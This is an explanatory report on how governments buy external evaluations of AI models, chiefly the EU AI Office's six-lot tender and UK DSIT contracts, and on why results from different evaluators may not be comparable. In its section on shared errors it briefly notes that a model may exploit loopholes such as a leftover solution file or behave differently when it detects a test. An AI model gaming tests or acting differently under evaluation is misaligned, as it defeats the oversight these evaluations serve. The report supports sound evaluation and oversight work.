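# Procuring external AI evaluations: how tenders are specified and whether their results can be compared

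## What a buyer of AI evaluations has to decide

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it a set of tasks and scoring the results, usually to learn how good the system is at something or how much harm someone could do with it. Most evaluations now test large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on tasks that range from answering multiple-choice questions to breaking into a simulated company network. Developers test their own models, and governments and regulators also pay external evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, to test them.

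To hire an external evaluator, a public buyer issues a tender, a formal invitation to bid with documents that set out what the buyer wants and how it will judge the bids. The buyer must decide whether to prescribe a method or only state the question. If each contractor picks its own method, the results may be hard to compare. If the buyer prescribes one, every contractor repeats any mistakes in it. The decision affects comparability, the degree to which a difference between two results reflects the systems tested rather than how the evaluators tested them.

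### From tender to report

Some buyers have legal duties that they cannot fulfil by reading a developer's paperwork. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or when it needs to investigate systemic risks (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and it has put out a €9.08 million tender in six lots (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*). SecureBio (2026), which evaluates biological risks, announced that it belongs to the consortium that won one of those lots and that it already held a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. External evaluators also assess models under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose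 models, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought advice on what qualifications and independence they should have.

*Writing Terms of Reference for an Evaluation* (Roberts, Khattri and Wessal, 2011), a World Bank guide to evaluating public programmes, notes that in-house staff may cost less than outside evaluators if they have the time and expertise. But funders may doubt the objectivity of staff who have a stake in the result, and hiring outsiders lets the buyer choose the mix of skills. The buyer then needs to check that the outsiders are independent. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), when assessing an expert's independence, the European Commission must consider shared ownership, management and personnel, and any contracts between the expert and an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.

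Roberts and colleagues describe a process that starts with the buyer drafting terms of reference, which cover the purpose, questions, scope, expected approach, team qualifications, deliverables and often the budget. Bidders send in questions by a deadline, and the buyer shares the answers with all of them and sometimes revises the document. The remaining steps are proposals, a contract, a detailed work plan, the testing and a report that the buyer reviews. The Commission can also use a shorter route, in which it draws up a standing list of experts after an open call and picks from the list without a further selection procedure.

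If the tender leaves the method open, the buyer can ask for a full methodology in the proposal or as the first deliverable after signing. Either gives the buyer a chance to align several contractors before anyone runs a test. For AI evaluations, the buyer also has to consider access to the model. The Commission can require a provider to open its model through a programming interface, to hand over the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or to let evaluators inspect and modify the system while it runs. Two contractors with different access can run different tests, however carefully the buyer words the question.

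### One question, three tests

Suppose a regulator asks three contractors whether a certain model materially helps a novice attack a computer network.

One contractor writes a set of questions and short exercises. In cybersecurity the usual exercise is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Such a test is quick, and software can score it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated tests especially to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they cannot meet every objective. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also uses capture-the-flag challenges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced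 in April 2026, succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level challenges. No model could complete challenges at that level a year earlier. AISI adds that even expert challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps together.

Another contractor therefore builds a simulated network and runs the model in it as an agent, which uses tools and decides its own next step. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an open set of such networks, also argues against relying on isolated challenges. AISI's version, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

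Neither test involves novices. The remaining contractor recruits some and runs an uplift study, which compares people with and without access to the model. AISI commissioned one from RAND, a nonprofit research institute, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 157 participants of differing skill to attempt three complete attack chains with or without AI tools, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the differences were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect, and almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for technical participants.

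Each contractor has a respectable reason for its choice, yet the regulator could receive three different answers to the same question: "highly skilled", "sometimes takes over the whole network" and "little measurable help". Something similar has already happened. After the human trial, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent running on newer models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a little human help when a process hung. RAND had first found limited evidence that AI helped, but then concluded that attack skills were within reach of anyone who could install the software.

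But the later study used newer models and also replaced the person typing into a chatbot with an agent. Sperisen and colleagues measured the agent and inferred what a novice could do with it. That inference is fair, given how little guidance the agent needed, but we can't tell from the two studies how much of the reversal came from better models and how much from the change of test. Separating the two would require running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges, or giving the 2026 agent to a new group of novices.

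### The parts of a test

The ability, behaviour or risk that an evaluation is meant to measure is its construct. The three contractors here measured different constructs: knowledge and isolated skill, autonomous attack, and the difference the model makes to a person. *Best Practice*, guidance for external evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), tells evaluators to define the construct precisely before they start and to list what it leaves out. The regulator's question leaves open, among other things, whether an 18-point gain on the easiest task is "material" and whether the novice works alone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) discusses whether to test individuals or groups and concludes that there is no single right answer, but that the choice should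 match the threat the buyer has in mind. If the buyer leaves such choices open, each contractor will make its own.

The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model carries out a test. It includes limits on the model's effort, commonly a cap on tokens, which are the fragments of text a model reads and writes. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the evaluation company Irregular gave models large budgets and a tool that let them keep track of more of their own history. Success rates rose, and about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI could not say precisely how much of the performance came from the model and how much from the harness.

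Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance, or the performance relevant to the question. The evaluator repeatedly adjusts prompts and settings, ideally on practice items kept separate from the ones it will report. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the objective should decide whether to test best-case performance or performance in expected use. The novice question does not fit either category well. A novice does not prompt like an expert, and half of the participants with AI access in the RAND trial met refusals from the model. A contractor that switches off the safeguards behind such refusals, or hires experts to write the prompts, learns what the model can do under better conditions than a novice would have. That may still be what the regulator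 needs, if an expert could package the model's output for novices.

Scoring turns the record of a test into a result, and different scoring rules can produce different but correct results from the same record. Mythos Preview's ten attempts at The Last Ones score 30 percent if the evaluator counts completed attacks, 69 percent if it averages the share of steps completed, and a pass if one success in ten is enough.

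Repeatability is how closely results agree when one evaluator repeats a test with the same method. Language models vary from run to run even with their randomness setting at zero, partly because of how providers group requests on their servers. Results vary more when samples are small. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If the true success rate were 30 percent, an evaluator that made only three attempts would see no successes about a third of the time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different evaluators measure the same thing. It is harder to achieve because evaluators also differ in harness, elicitation and scoring.

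### Three ways to specify the work

With a question-based specification, the regulator publishes its question about novices and networks and leaves the method to the bidders. Roberts and colleagues lean towards this approach, advising buyers not to be overly prescriptive and pointing out that an open method lets bidders compete on the quality of their designs. *How do I prepare and distribute Request for Proposal*, a guide from the evaluation resource site BetterEvaluation, describes some buyers suggesting a design and others asking bidders to develop one. This advice comes from programme evaluation, where a buyer typically wants one good study of one programme, and it offers little guidance to a buyer that must compare three studies of three models.

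A method-based specification prescribes the procedure. The regulator would name the simulated network and its version, the harness, a budget of 100 million tokens, ten attempts per model, and average steps completed as the score. Contractors' results could then differ mainly through chance and error. However, the buyer has to know the right method in advance, and methods in this field become outdated quickly. Only months after human participants had found the harder capture-the-flag challenges nearly impossible, Sperisen and colleagues concluded that such challenges may be close to saturation, the point at which strong models all score near the top. If the prescribed test became saturated, the contractor would still have to run it.

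With a performance-based specification, the regulator accepts any method that a contractor can show to be accurate and consistent within stated limits. It might require that repeated tests of one model agree within five percentage points, and that the method give the correct result for two reference models whose effect on novices is already known. The second requirement is harder to meet because someone must first measure that effect in a human trial, which can take weeks to months. RAND's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and by April the agents had overtaken its results.

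A regulator can also specify some parts of an evaluation and leave others open, for instance by fixing the scoring but not the harness. Whether this works depends on how the buyer plans to use the results.

### Four comparisons

A buyer that wants to compare models needs the same tasks, the same scoring and the same allowance of effort for each, but not necessarily identical prompts. The Network's guide says that scoring should always be comparable, while the conditions under which models produce their answers should be uniform only as far as the goal requires, because a prompt that suits a model badly is a poor test of what that model can do. A cap on tokens can also affect the comparison. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, newer models gained more from extra computation than older ones did, so the gap between two models depended on where the evaluator stopped the test. If one contractor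 tests every model, it can apply its own method consistently, and the tender need not prescribe one.

To compare model versions over time, a buyer has to keep the test fixed. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with 80 percent reliability. With a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, a budget of 50 million tokens makes the trend about 60 percent steeper. A buyer that changed the budget midway would therefore mistake the effect of that change for progress in AI. But a fixed test eventually becomes too easy to measure further progress. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the same suite, even with the 2.5 million token budget. The buyer then needs a bridging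 test, in which the same model takes both the old test and the new one, to learn how the two scales relate.

A tender has to specify the most when the buyer wants to compare results from different contractors. If one firm tests model A and another tests model B, the buyer cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or the firms. The buyer needs either tasks, scoring rules and settings that every contractor runs in the same way, or a model that both firms test so that their results can be linked. The tender can specify less when both firms test the same model and the buyer only wants a second opinion. Different methods then help, because agreement between two different tests is better evidence than agreement between two runs of the same test.

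The last comparison is with a fixed risk threshold, such as a level of capability above which a regulator would demand stronger safeguards. Each contractor has to judge correctly which side of the threshold the model falls on, but their results don't otherwise have to match. This makes weak elicitation the main danger. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. If the regulator defines its threshold as a test score, it also has to fix the token budget and the harness, or the threshold will in effect differ between contractors. A threshold defined by real-world help to novices can accommodate several methods, but each contractor must then explain how its test score supports a judgment about how much the model would help them.

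### When the results agree and are wrong

According to AISI, no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Three contractors working under the same cap of 10 million tokens would all have reported that current models could not complete the full attack. Their results would have been comparable, but the regulator would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

The Network's guide lists further errors that contractors can share. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may find a loophole, such as a solution file left in the test environment. It may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. A provider may also serve a degraded copy of the model, so the guide recommends comparing results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This comparison will catch a broken set-up,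 but it also nudges external evaluators towards the developer's numbers, which is a drawback when the buyer hired them for an independent view.

Contractors can also get consistent results while measuring the wrong thing. Language models do well on written biology tests, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial with 153 participants in which 5.2 percent of novices with a language model completed a laboratory workflow, against 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. Having more evaluators repeat the written tests would not have revealed this. Similarly, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. A second contractor using the same network could not have determined this either.

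## What current AI evaluation contracts and rules ask for

The European Commission is using a €9.08 million tender to hire evaluators before anyone has decided what the tests will be. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict a model's availability or ask its provider to reduce a risk, and the contractors will support the assessments behind such decisions. A provider facing a restriction could reasonably ask whether another contractor would have reached the same result.

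### The Commission's six lots

Organisations could bid separately for each lot of the tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). Five lots each cover one kind of risk. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M here*, a post by an adviser on EU procurement, gives the budgets:

- €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
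- €2 million for cyber offence
- €1.8 million for loss of control, meaning systems too autonomous or deceptive for people to direct
- €1.2 million for harmful manipulation
- €1.2 million for sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech

The remaining €1.08 million is for lot 6, which covers software for testing models as agents. The Romanian tender database licitatia.ro (2025) lists a slightly higher total of €9.33 million.

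The five risk lots share a list of tasks, though the tasks' scope varies by lot. The Commission's published description specifies only some parts of each task.

| Task | What the description fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office | The outputs: a risk model, scenarios and thresholds | How to model the risk and where to set the thresholds |
| New evaluation tools | The output, and that the tools stay private to the Commission | The type of task, the harness and the scoring |
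| Existing public evaluations | That the contractor fits them into the risk framework | Which evaluations to use, and with what settings |
| Reference procedure and reporting template | The output | What the procedure requires |
| On-demand evaluations | Two examples of method: red-teaming and uplift studies | The question and design of each study |
| Risk monitoring | Regular briefings, with a list of topics | How the contractor gathers and weighs the evidence |

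The published description names only two testing methods for the risk lots, the uplift study and red-teaming (attacking a system to find out how it fails), and it gives both as examples. Otherwise the Commission mostly specifies outputs. The full technical specifications may specify more. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, wrote in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that bidders could get them through the official notice. The published description also omits the award criteria, so it doesn't show how much a bidder's proposed method counted towards winning.

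As described, the tender is even more open than a question-based specification, because the Commission has asked for a contractor to help it work out which questions to ask.

### A method agreed after the award

In the cyber lot, for instance, the workshops might choose a scenario in which an inexperienced criminal tries to encrypt a hospital's files and demand a ransom. The risk model would break the attack into steps, and the threshold might be a certain rise in the share of novices who complete them all. The contractor would then need a test involving novices, or a good argument for doing without them. The tender would also allow the workshops to choose a skilled group looking for unknown software flaws, which would change the construct and make a test with novices useless.

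The Commission had good reason to leave this open. Bids were due on 25 August 2025, and at least one of the contracts runs to the end of 2028. At the pace AISI measured, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double seven or eight times over a three-year contract. A test written into the tender in mid-2025 would probably become too easy well before the contract ended.

Settling the method after the award also has drawbacks. Bidders could describe an approach but had to price a test that did not yet exist. The contractor helps to set the threshold, builds the tools, writes the procedure and may then carry out evaluations under it, which gives it an incentive to favour scenarios that suit the tests it already owns. The AI Office takes part in the workshops and can object, but it is hiring contractors partly because it needs their expertise.

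The budget may narrow the choice of method too. The CBRN lot pays about €600,000 a year, shared among six organisations. By comparison, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2024) paid the security company Grey Swan £440,000 for four months' work on cyber tests and safeguards. Unless the Commission pays separately for on-demand studies, it probably cannot afford many large trials with human participants. Contractors would then have to rely more on automated tests, even if human trials suited the risk model better.

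### Comparing lots and successive contractors

The Commission could end up with five procedures, one for each risk. The tasks can mostly differ, since nobody needs to know whether 40 percent on a virology test is better than 40 percent on a hacking test, but the AI Office needs to know how serious each result is. If the cyber contractor sets its threshold at "some help to an expert" and the CBRN contractor sets its at "enough help for a novice to finish", the same model could cross one threshold and not the other because the contractors defined them differently.

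Unequal token budgets could also make a model look safer in one risk area than in another. A shared reporting template with a field for the token budget would show the difference, but the tender lists the template among the tasks of each lot.

Lot 6 covers an interface for agent evaluations, cloud support, and a methodology for testing models on many kinds of benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule). If every contractor ran its agent tests through this interface, the AI Office could hold the tools, limits and logging constant, and rerun a test without rebuilding the contractor's set-up. But the Commission tendered all six lots together, so the other contractors may start building tests before the interface is ready and then have to adapt them. Any fault in the interface's software would also affect every lot that used it. The interface would do little for uplift studies, where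 much of the variation comes from the participants.

Comparisons over time depend on what the Commission receives at the end of the contract. Because the new tools are private to the Commission, it could give them to another contractor in 2029. If the procedure covers the harness, elicitation and scoring in detail, the new contractor would in effect follow a method-based specification that its predecessor wrote. If it covers only the headings of a report, the new contractor would decide those details itself, and the results might be comparable only in layout.

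Keeping the tools private makes test questions less likely to end up in a model's training data, but it also prevents providers and academics from repeating the test. Anyone can run the public evaluations that contractors must bring into the framework, though a model may have seen the answers. Both are therefore useful to the Commission, especially if it runs them on the same model and looks for a gap between the scores.

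### What the winners have promised

The CBRN lot went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI, which models AI risk, as partners. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for CBRN expertise and Equistamp for building evaluations. Over three years, the consortium plans to deliver risk models, scenarios and thresholds, test frontier models, and shape "standardised reporting procedures for CBRN risks". That wording suggests the reporting standard would cover only this lot, not all five.

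For its share of the work, SecureBio says it will adapt established evaluations, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones where coverage of biological threats is thin. It also plans human baselining, which means giving people the same test so that a model's score can be compared with theirs. These baselines could help later contractors more than the testing procedure itself, because a finding that a model outscored expert virologists is still meaningful after the harness changes, provided the experts answered the same questions under known conditions. SecureBio will also build infrastructure for consistent biological evaluations, so the AI Office will need to make sure that infrastructure works with whatever lot 6 produces.

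The Commission chose a consultancy, Technopolis Group, for sociotechnical risks. Technopolis's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) lists the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark as collaborators, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work began with a meeting in January 2026. Its deliverables include a risk-modelling approach, assessment tools, regular monitoring reports, evaluations as needed and a "technical compliance toolkit", which is not on FAR.AI's list. Two winners of the same tender thus describe their deliverables differently, although their task lists are largely the same. Some of the difference is publicity wording, and some arises because bioweapons and biased answers are different kinds of risk. It still suggests that a common format will not emerge unless the AI Office requires one.

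Some organisations appear in several roles. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot, and Technopolis had helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for providers. Staff who work on more than one lot can spread good practices and make results more alike, but they may also miss the same problems in each lot, which would make agreement between lots weaker evidence than it seems.

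### What providers must show under the code

Providers also hire external evaluators. Under the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), providers of the most capable models commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the model's behaviour rather than a flaw in the test, such as leaked answers. External validity means the result also holds outside the test. The code lets providers choose their methods, as in a performance-based specification, but sets no numerical limits on how far two results may differ.

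The code's definition of reproducibility is also too narrow for a buyer with several contractors. It means getting consistent results from the same data, source code and conditions, so that other people can check the work. An evaluator could meet it by handing over a complete, well-documented test. A second evaluator might start from the same question, build a different test and reach the opposite answer, and both would still comply with the code.

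Providers who sign also commit to strong elicitation that matches what realistic misusers could achieve. For each systemic risk, they must bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. The code allows exceptions when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or when the provider has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none.

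Two external evaluators may therefore test the same model, one hired by its provider and one by the Commission. Suppose the provider's evaluator reports that the model helps little with cyberattacks, and the Commission's reports that it helps a lot. The provider may have picked a lenient evaluator, or the Commission's private test may measure something else. The AI Office could better judge which explanation is right if both evaluators had also run the same public evaluation on the same version of the model. Matching results on that evaluation would suggest that the gap came from differences between the private tests rather than from how the evaluators worked, and conflicting results would suggest the reverse.

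### How the UK buys tests

The UK has bought AI evaluations since 2023, and the specifications in its notices vary widely. The Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became AISI, bought cyber evaluations from the security firm Trail of Bits for £406,100, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement portal. The taskforce justified the purchase by citing the firm's unique capability, and the notice lists price as the only award criterion.

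Under a September 2024 contract, DSIT (2024) paid Pattern Labs, now Irregular, £459,000 over nine months to plan a suite of evaluations for capabilities that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with having no AI. The supplier then had to design the questions and explain why the suite was comprehensive and each evaluation robust. DSIT fixed the baseline but left the priorities and test design to the supplier. Written justifications let a reviewer see where two suppliers' suites differ and whether the difference was deliberate, but they do not make the results comparable.

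Other British contracts specify the format of the evaluation. Grey Swan had to create capture-the-flag scenarios for specific skills and a longer exercise that simulated an entire attack, none of which could be public. In December 2024, DSIT (2025) hired the research organisation Rethink Priorities for £545,000 to build capture-the-flag challenges that each test one skill an attack requires. The department also specified formats for biology and chemistry. DSIT's *AI Safety Institute: LLM Bio Benchmarking* asked for automated benchmarks covering the full range of relevant capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* set out two methodologies for suppliers to help develop, which included calibrating automated graders, the software that marks a model's answers.

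A fixed format still leaves many choices to the supplier. The author of a capture-the-flag challenge decides how obscure the weakness is, what hints the model gets and whether it can earn partial credit. Two suppliers could each deliver 50 challenges for "offensive cyber skills", and the same model might solve 70 percent of one set and 30 percent of the other. Grey Swan, Pattern Labs and Rethink Priorities all worked on cyber tests for DSIT between June 2024 and September 2025. Running one model on all three suppliers' tests with the same harness would show how much the choice of supplier changes the result.

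DSIT seems to have bought mainly tests rather than finished judgments about models. It asked Pattern Labs for advice on how to use the evaluations, which suggests its own staff expected to run them. If one team runs every test, it can give each model the same tools and token budget, whoever wrote the tasks. Suppliers then affect the results through how hard their tasks are and what they cover, which the team can study by running several models on them. In on-demand evaluations like those in the EU tender, the contractor's harness and elicitation also affect the results.

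The British market is also open to suppliers of separate parts. DSIT's *AISI Industry Day* (2025) invited firms to a supplier event in March 2025 if they develop evaluations, run studies with human participants, build simulated networks and agent tools, or specialise in elicitation, including by further training a model. A buyer that purchases these parts separately can change the tests while keeping the harness constant, but it needs its own engineers to assemble the parts and find faults.

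A larger contract followed in July 2025. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) reports 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms, and a £5 million award to Rethink Priorities UK, twice the initial estimate. Quality counted for 70 percent of the score, price for 20 and social value for 10. The proposed method and the team presumably both came under quality, but the notice does not break that figure down, so it is unclear how much each counted. The notice describes the work in little more detail than "high quality research and evaluations".

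The public often learns about these contracts late. The Rethink Priorities notice for capture-the-flag challenges appeared two days after the contract ended, and another, for a fund to buy evaluations, six months after. The notices describe deliverables in a few lines, without test designs, numbers of tasks or the standard the work had to meet before DSIT accepted it. DSIT has reason to keep the tasks secret, since a developer could train a model on them, but it could still publish its acceptance standard. For example, if it published a requirement that two graders agree on 95 percent of answers, outsiders would know how reliable the scoring is without seeing any question.

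Much less is public about SecureBio's contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio says that the work concerns biological evaluations, but it gives no price, dates or method. If SecureBio used some of the same questions in both contracts, and both governments agreed, they could compare results for the same model. Because SecureBio would have produced both sets of results, the comparison would reveal little about whether an independent team would agree.

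### Singapore's matched pairs

Singapore tried a more collaborative approach in its Global AI Assurance Pilot (2025). The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations deploying AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each pair decided together what to test and how. The tester could turn the deployer's knowledge of what the application was for and which errors would hurt someone into a measurement.

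The pilot tested applications, which combine a model with a company's own data and software, whereas the EU tender covers general-purpose models. Joint design is more attractive for applications because a hospital that summarises medical reports and a bank that drafts messages to clients differ on what counts as a serious error, and a common test would miss most of what matters to either. The organisers concluded that the context should determine which risks to test and that ready-made test data would often not fit. As a result, the applications could not be ranked, but nobody needed a ranking.

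The Authority then used the pilot to draft a starter kit of common tests for applications built on language models. It had let pairs choose freely before looking for shared problems. The EU tender also asks contractors to explore and then write a procedure, but the contractor does both within one contract, whereas Singapore could compare the experience of 17 pairs before suggesting what everyone should do. A regulator without time for a separate pilot could still get some of this benefit by having several contractors try a small version of the task before it adopts a procedure.

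### Who should develop the evaluations

A government can build evaluations in a public institute. Staff who test every model keep their test harness, records and earlier results, and they can work with secrets the government would not share with a contractor. The European Commission moved in this direction in 2024, when it called for a pilot of Union Testing Facilities, public facilities that would help national authorities check AI systems already on the market. The pilot was to deliver a validated set of test procedures and training material for those authorities.

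The main obstacle is staff. The Future of Life Institute newsletter quotes Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, as saying that "most member states are almost broke". Zenner warned that they were losing technical experts to better-paying companies. A public team may also repeat its own mistakes for years because nobody else runs its tests, though it can pay for an outside check. According to DSIT's *Justification* (2025), an award notice, the department paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review AISI's risk-assessment methods, a small sum compared with the price of a test suite. But DSIT awarded the contract without competition, on the grounds that only SaferAI could do the work, and SaferAI now helps to design risk assessments for the EU as well. There may be few reviewers who are independent of both the UK and EU programmes.

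Joint development, as in the EU tender, combines the regulator's knowledge of its legal duties with skills it cannot hire. It suits a new risk, where neither side could write a good specification alone, and it lets the regulator change course as models improve. The handover is its weak point because much of what makes a test work is known only to the people who built it. A successor with only the written procedure may get different results without knowing why. The Commission could check whether the procedure is complete by having someone outside the consortium run it while the original contractor is still available to explain the gaps.

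The open market gives a buyer the widest choice of ideas. DSIT wanted outside evaluations "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite" (DSIT, 2025), and it hired a firm called Smarter Society to administer a fund for them. The contract was worth £2.3 million, though it is unclear whether this included the money for evaluators. Such a fund can reach small teams with one excellent test, and the government can drop tests that fail. But the government then has to sort through tasks that vary in difficulty and quality and were not designed to fit together.

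Competition also depends on who can manage the paperwork. The procurement adviser who listed the EU budgets wrote that large AI tenders routinely go to the same consultants, who know the procedures but not the subject. They recommended that organisations with fewer than 15 people find a partner and that every bidder have at least one significant earlier project. The adviser may be biased, since their company helps bidders, and the CBRN award went to AI specialists. Still, FAR.AI and SecureBio won as part of a consortium, and a small team with a new method but no such connections would have struggled to compete.

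Comparability depends more on who runs the tasks and maintains the procedure than on who writes the tasks. A public team can buy tasks from ten suppliers and still compare models fairly if it runs all the tests itself. A government without enough engineers to do this could hire one contractor to build the tests and another to run them all. The builder would then have no part in scoring models, and the runner would quickly discover any gaps in the instructions.

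## What procurement and measurement theory predict

A regulator that buys an evaluation can check only some of what it paid for. It can count the tasks, confirm that the report arrived on time and rerun the scoring software. It can't easily see whether the contractor spent two days or two weeks improving the prompts, or whether anyone read the records of failed attempts to find out why the model failed. Economists have long studied this problem, usually in contracts with builders, teachers and defence suppliers. Their theories predict how a contractor will behave under a given contract, but whether two contractors' results can be compared is a separate, statistical question.

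### Paying for what the buyer can see

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies contracts for work with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the paper's mathematical version of this argument, a worker divides attention among tasks, and giving more to one makes it harder to give attention to the others, so the worker shifts towards whatever pays best.

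Their starkest result concerns a home renovation. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worthless if the builder ignores the unmeasured part, and that for a fixed fee the builder will do a certain amount of work and divide the time as the homeowner asks. Under a fixed fee, the homeowner gets some speed and some care. If the contract adds a bonus for speed, any time spent on detail reduces the builder's pay, so the builder neglects detail entirely. The homeowner therefore does best to offer no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

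It is easy to count the tests a contractor completes by the deadline, but hard to measure how thoroughly it elicits a model's abilities or searches for broken tasks and loopholes. A contract that paid per completed test would encourage contractors to neglect both, and the results would then tend to understate dangerous abilities.

The argument for a fixed fee depends on the contractor being willing to do decent work without a bonus. A firm that cares about its reputation or about AI risk may be willing, but a fixed fee gives no protection against a firm that does as little as it can. Holmstrom and Milgrom also think restrictions on outside work should be strictest where the main job is hardest to measure. An evaluator that sells services to AI developers has such outside work, and the developers can reward it with repeat business.

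Another remedy is to divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and reserve strong performance pay for the first. By the same logic, a regulator could pay one firm for each run of a standard test and pay another a fixed fee to look for abilities the test misses.

### Writing the plan in advance

A method-based specification is a detailed plan, which costs money to write. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) compared two ways of paying a builder to carry out such a plan. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder keeps any savings, so has a reason to keep costs down. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and adds a fee, which weakens that incentive but makes changes easier to agree. Bajari and Tadelis concluded that cost-plus contracts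 suit more complex projects.

Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, give a simplified version. Let τ be the probability that the plan covers everything that happens during the work. If it doesn't, the parties have to renegotiate, and the buyer loses more value under a fixed price than under cost-plus. It follows that the buyer should choose cost-plus when

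(1 − τ) × (extra value lost when a fixed-price plan fails) > (extra cost of cost-plus)

Suppose, for illustration, that cost-plus adds €100,000 to the bill and that a failed plan costs the buyer €400,000 more under a fixed price than under cost-plus. The buyer should choose cost-plus if the plan has more than a 25 percent chance of failing. Each further improvement to the plan costs more in a complex project, so the buyer will sensibly leave more of it unwritten, which makes failure more likely.

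Evidence from construction fits this account. In Northern California between 1995 and 2000, private buyers negotiated 44 percent of their non-residential building contracts, tending to do so for more complicated projects, and put 18 percent out to open competitive bidding. Public buyers used competitive bidding for 97 percent of their building contracts, mainly because procurement rules favour it as a guard against corruption and unequal treatment. Bajari and colleagues infer that the public sector loses efficiency on complex work. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) also estimate that the cost of adapting highway paving contracts midway is 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid.

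Bidders may also see the flaws in a plan before the buyer does. *Procurement with unforeseen contingencies* (2018) describes contractors who keep quiet about a flaw, win the contract and then renegotiate when they no longer face competition. On Boston's Big Dig highway project, more than 3,200 design flaws led to renegotiations and $1.1 billion in unplanned costs. An AI evaluator who notices that a tender's token budget is too small for current models has a similar reason to wait until after winning the contract to mention it, since the buyer will then have to pay for a larger budget.

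Flaws are harder to detect in an evaluation than in a building, though. When a wall doesn't fit, both parties can see it and argue about who pays. A test with leaked answers or too small a budget still produces a score, so the buyer may never learn that the plan failed. A flexible contract makes it cheaper to correct a flawed method, but only if someone notices the flaw. Flexibility also has a drawback that the theory leaves out, since a test that changes midway can't be used to track models over time.

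An earlier version of the theory, Bajari and Tadelis's *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (2000), concluded that producing in-house is better than buying when the product is more complex. That favours having public institutes such as AISI run evaluations instead of contractors, at least for governments that can hire the staff.

### Scoring the bids

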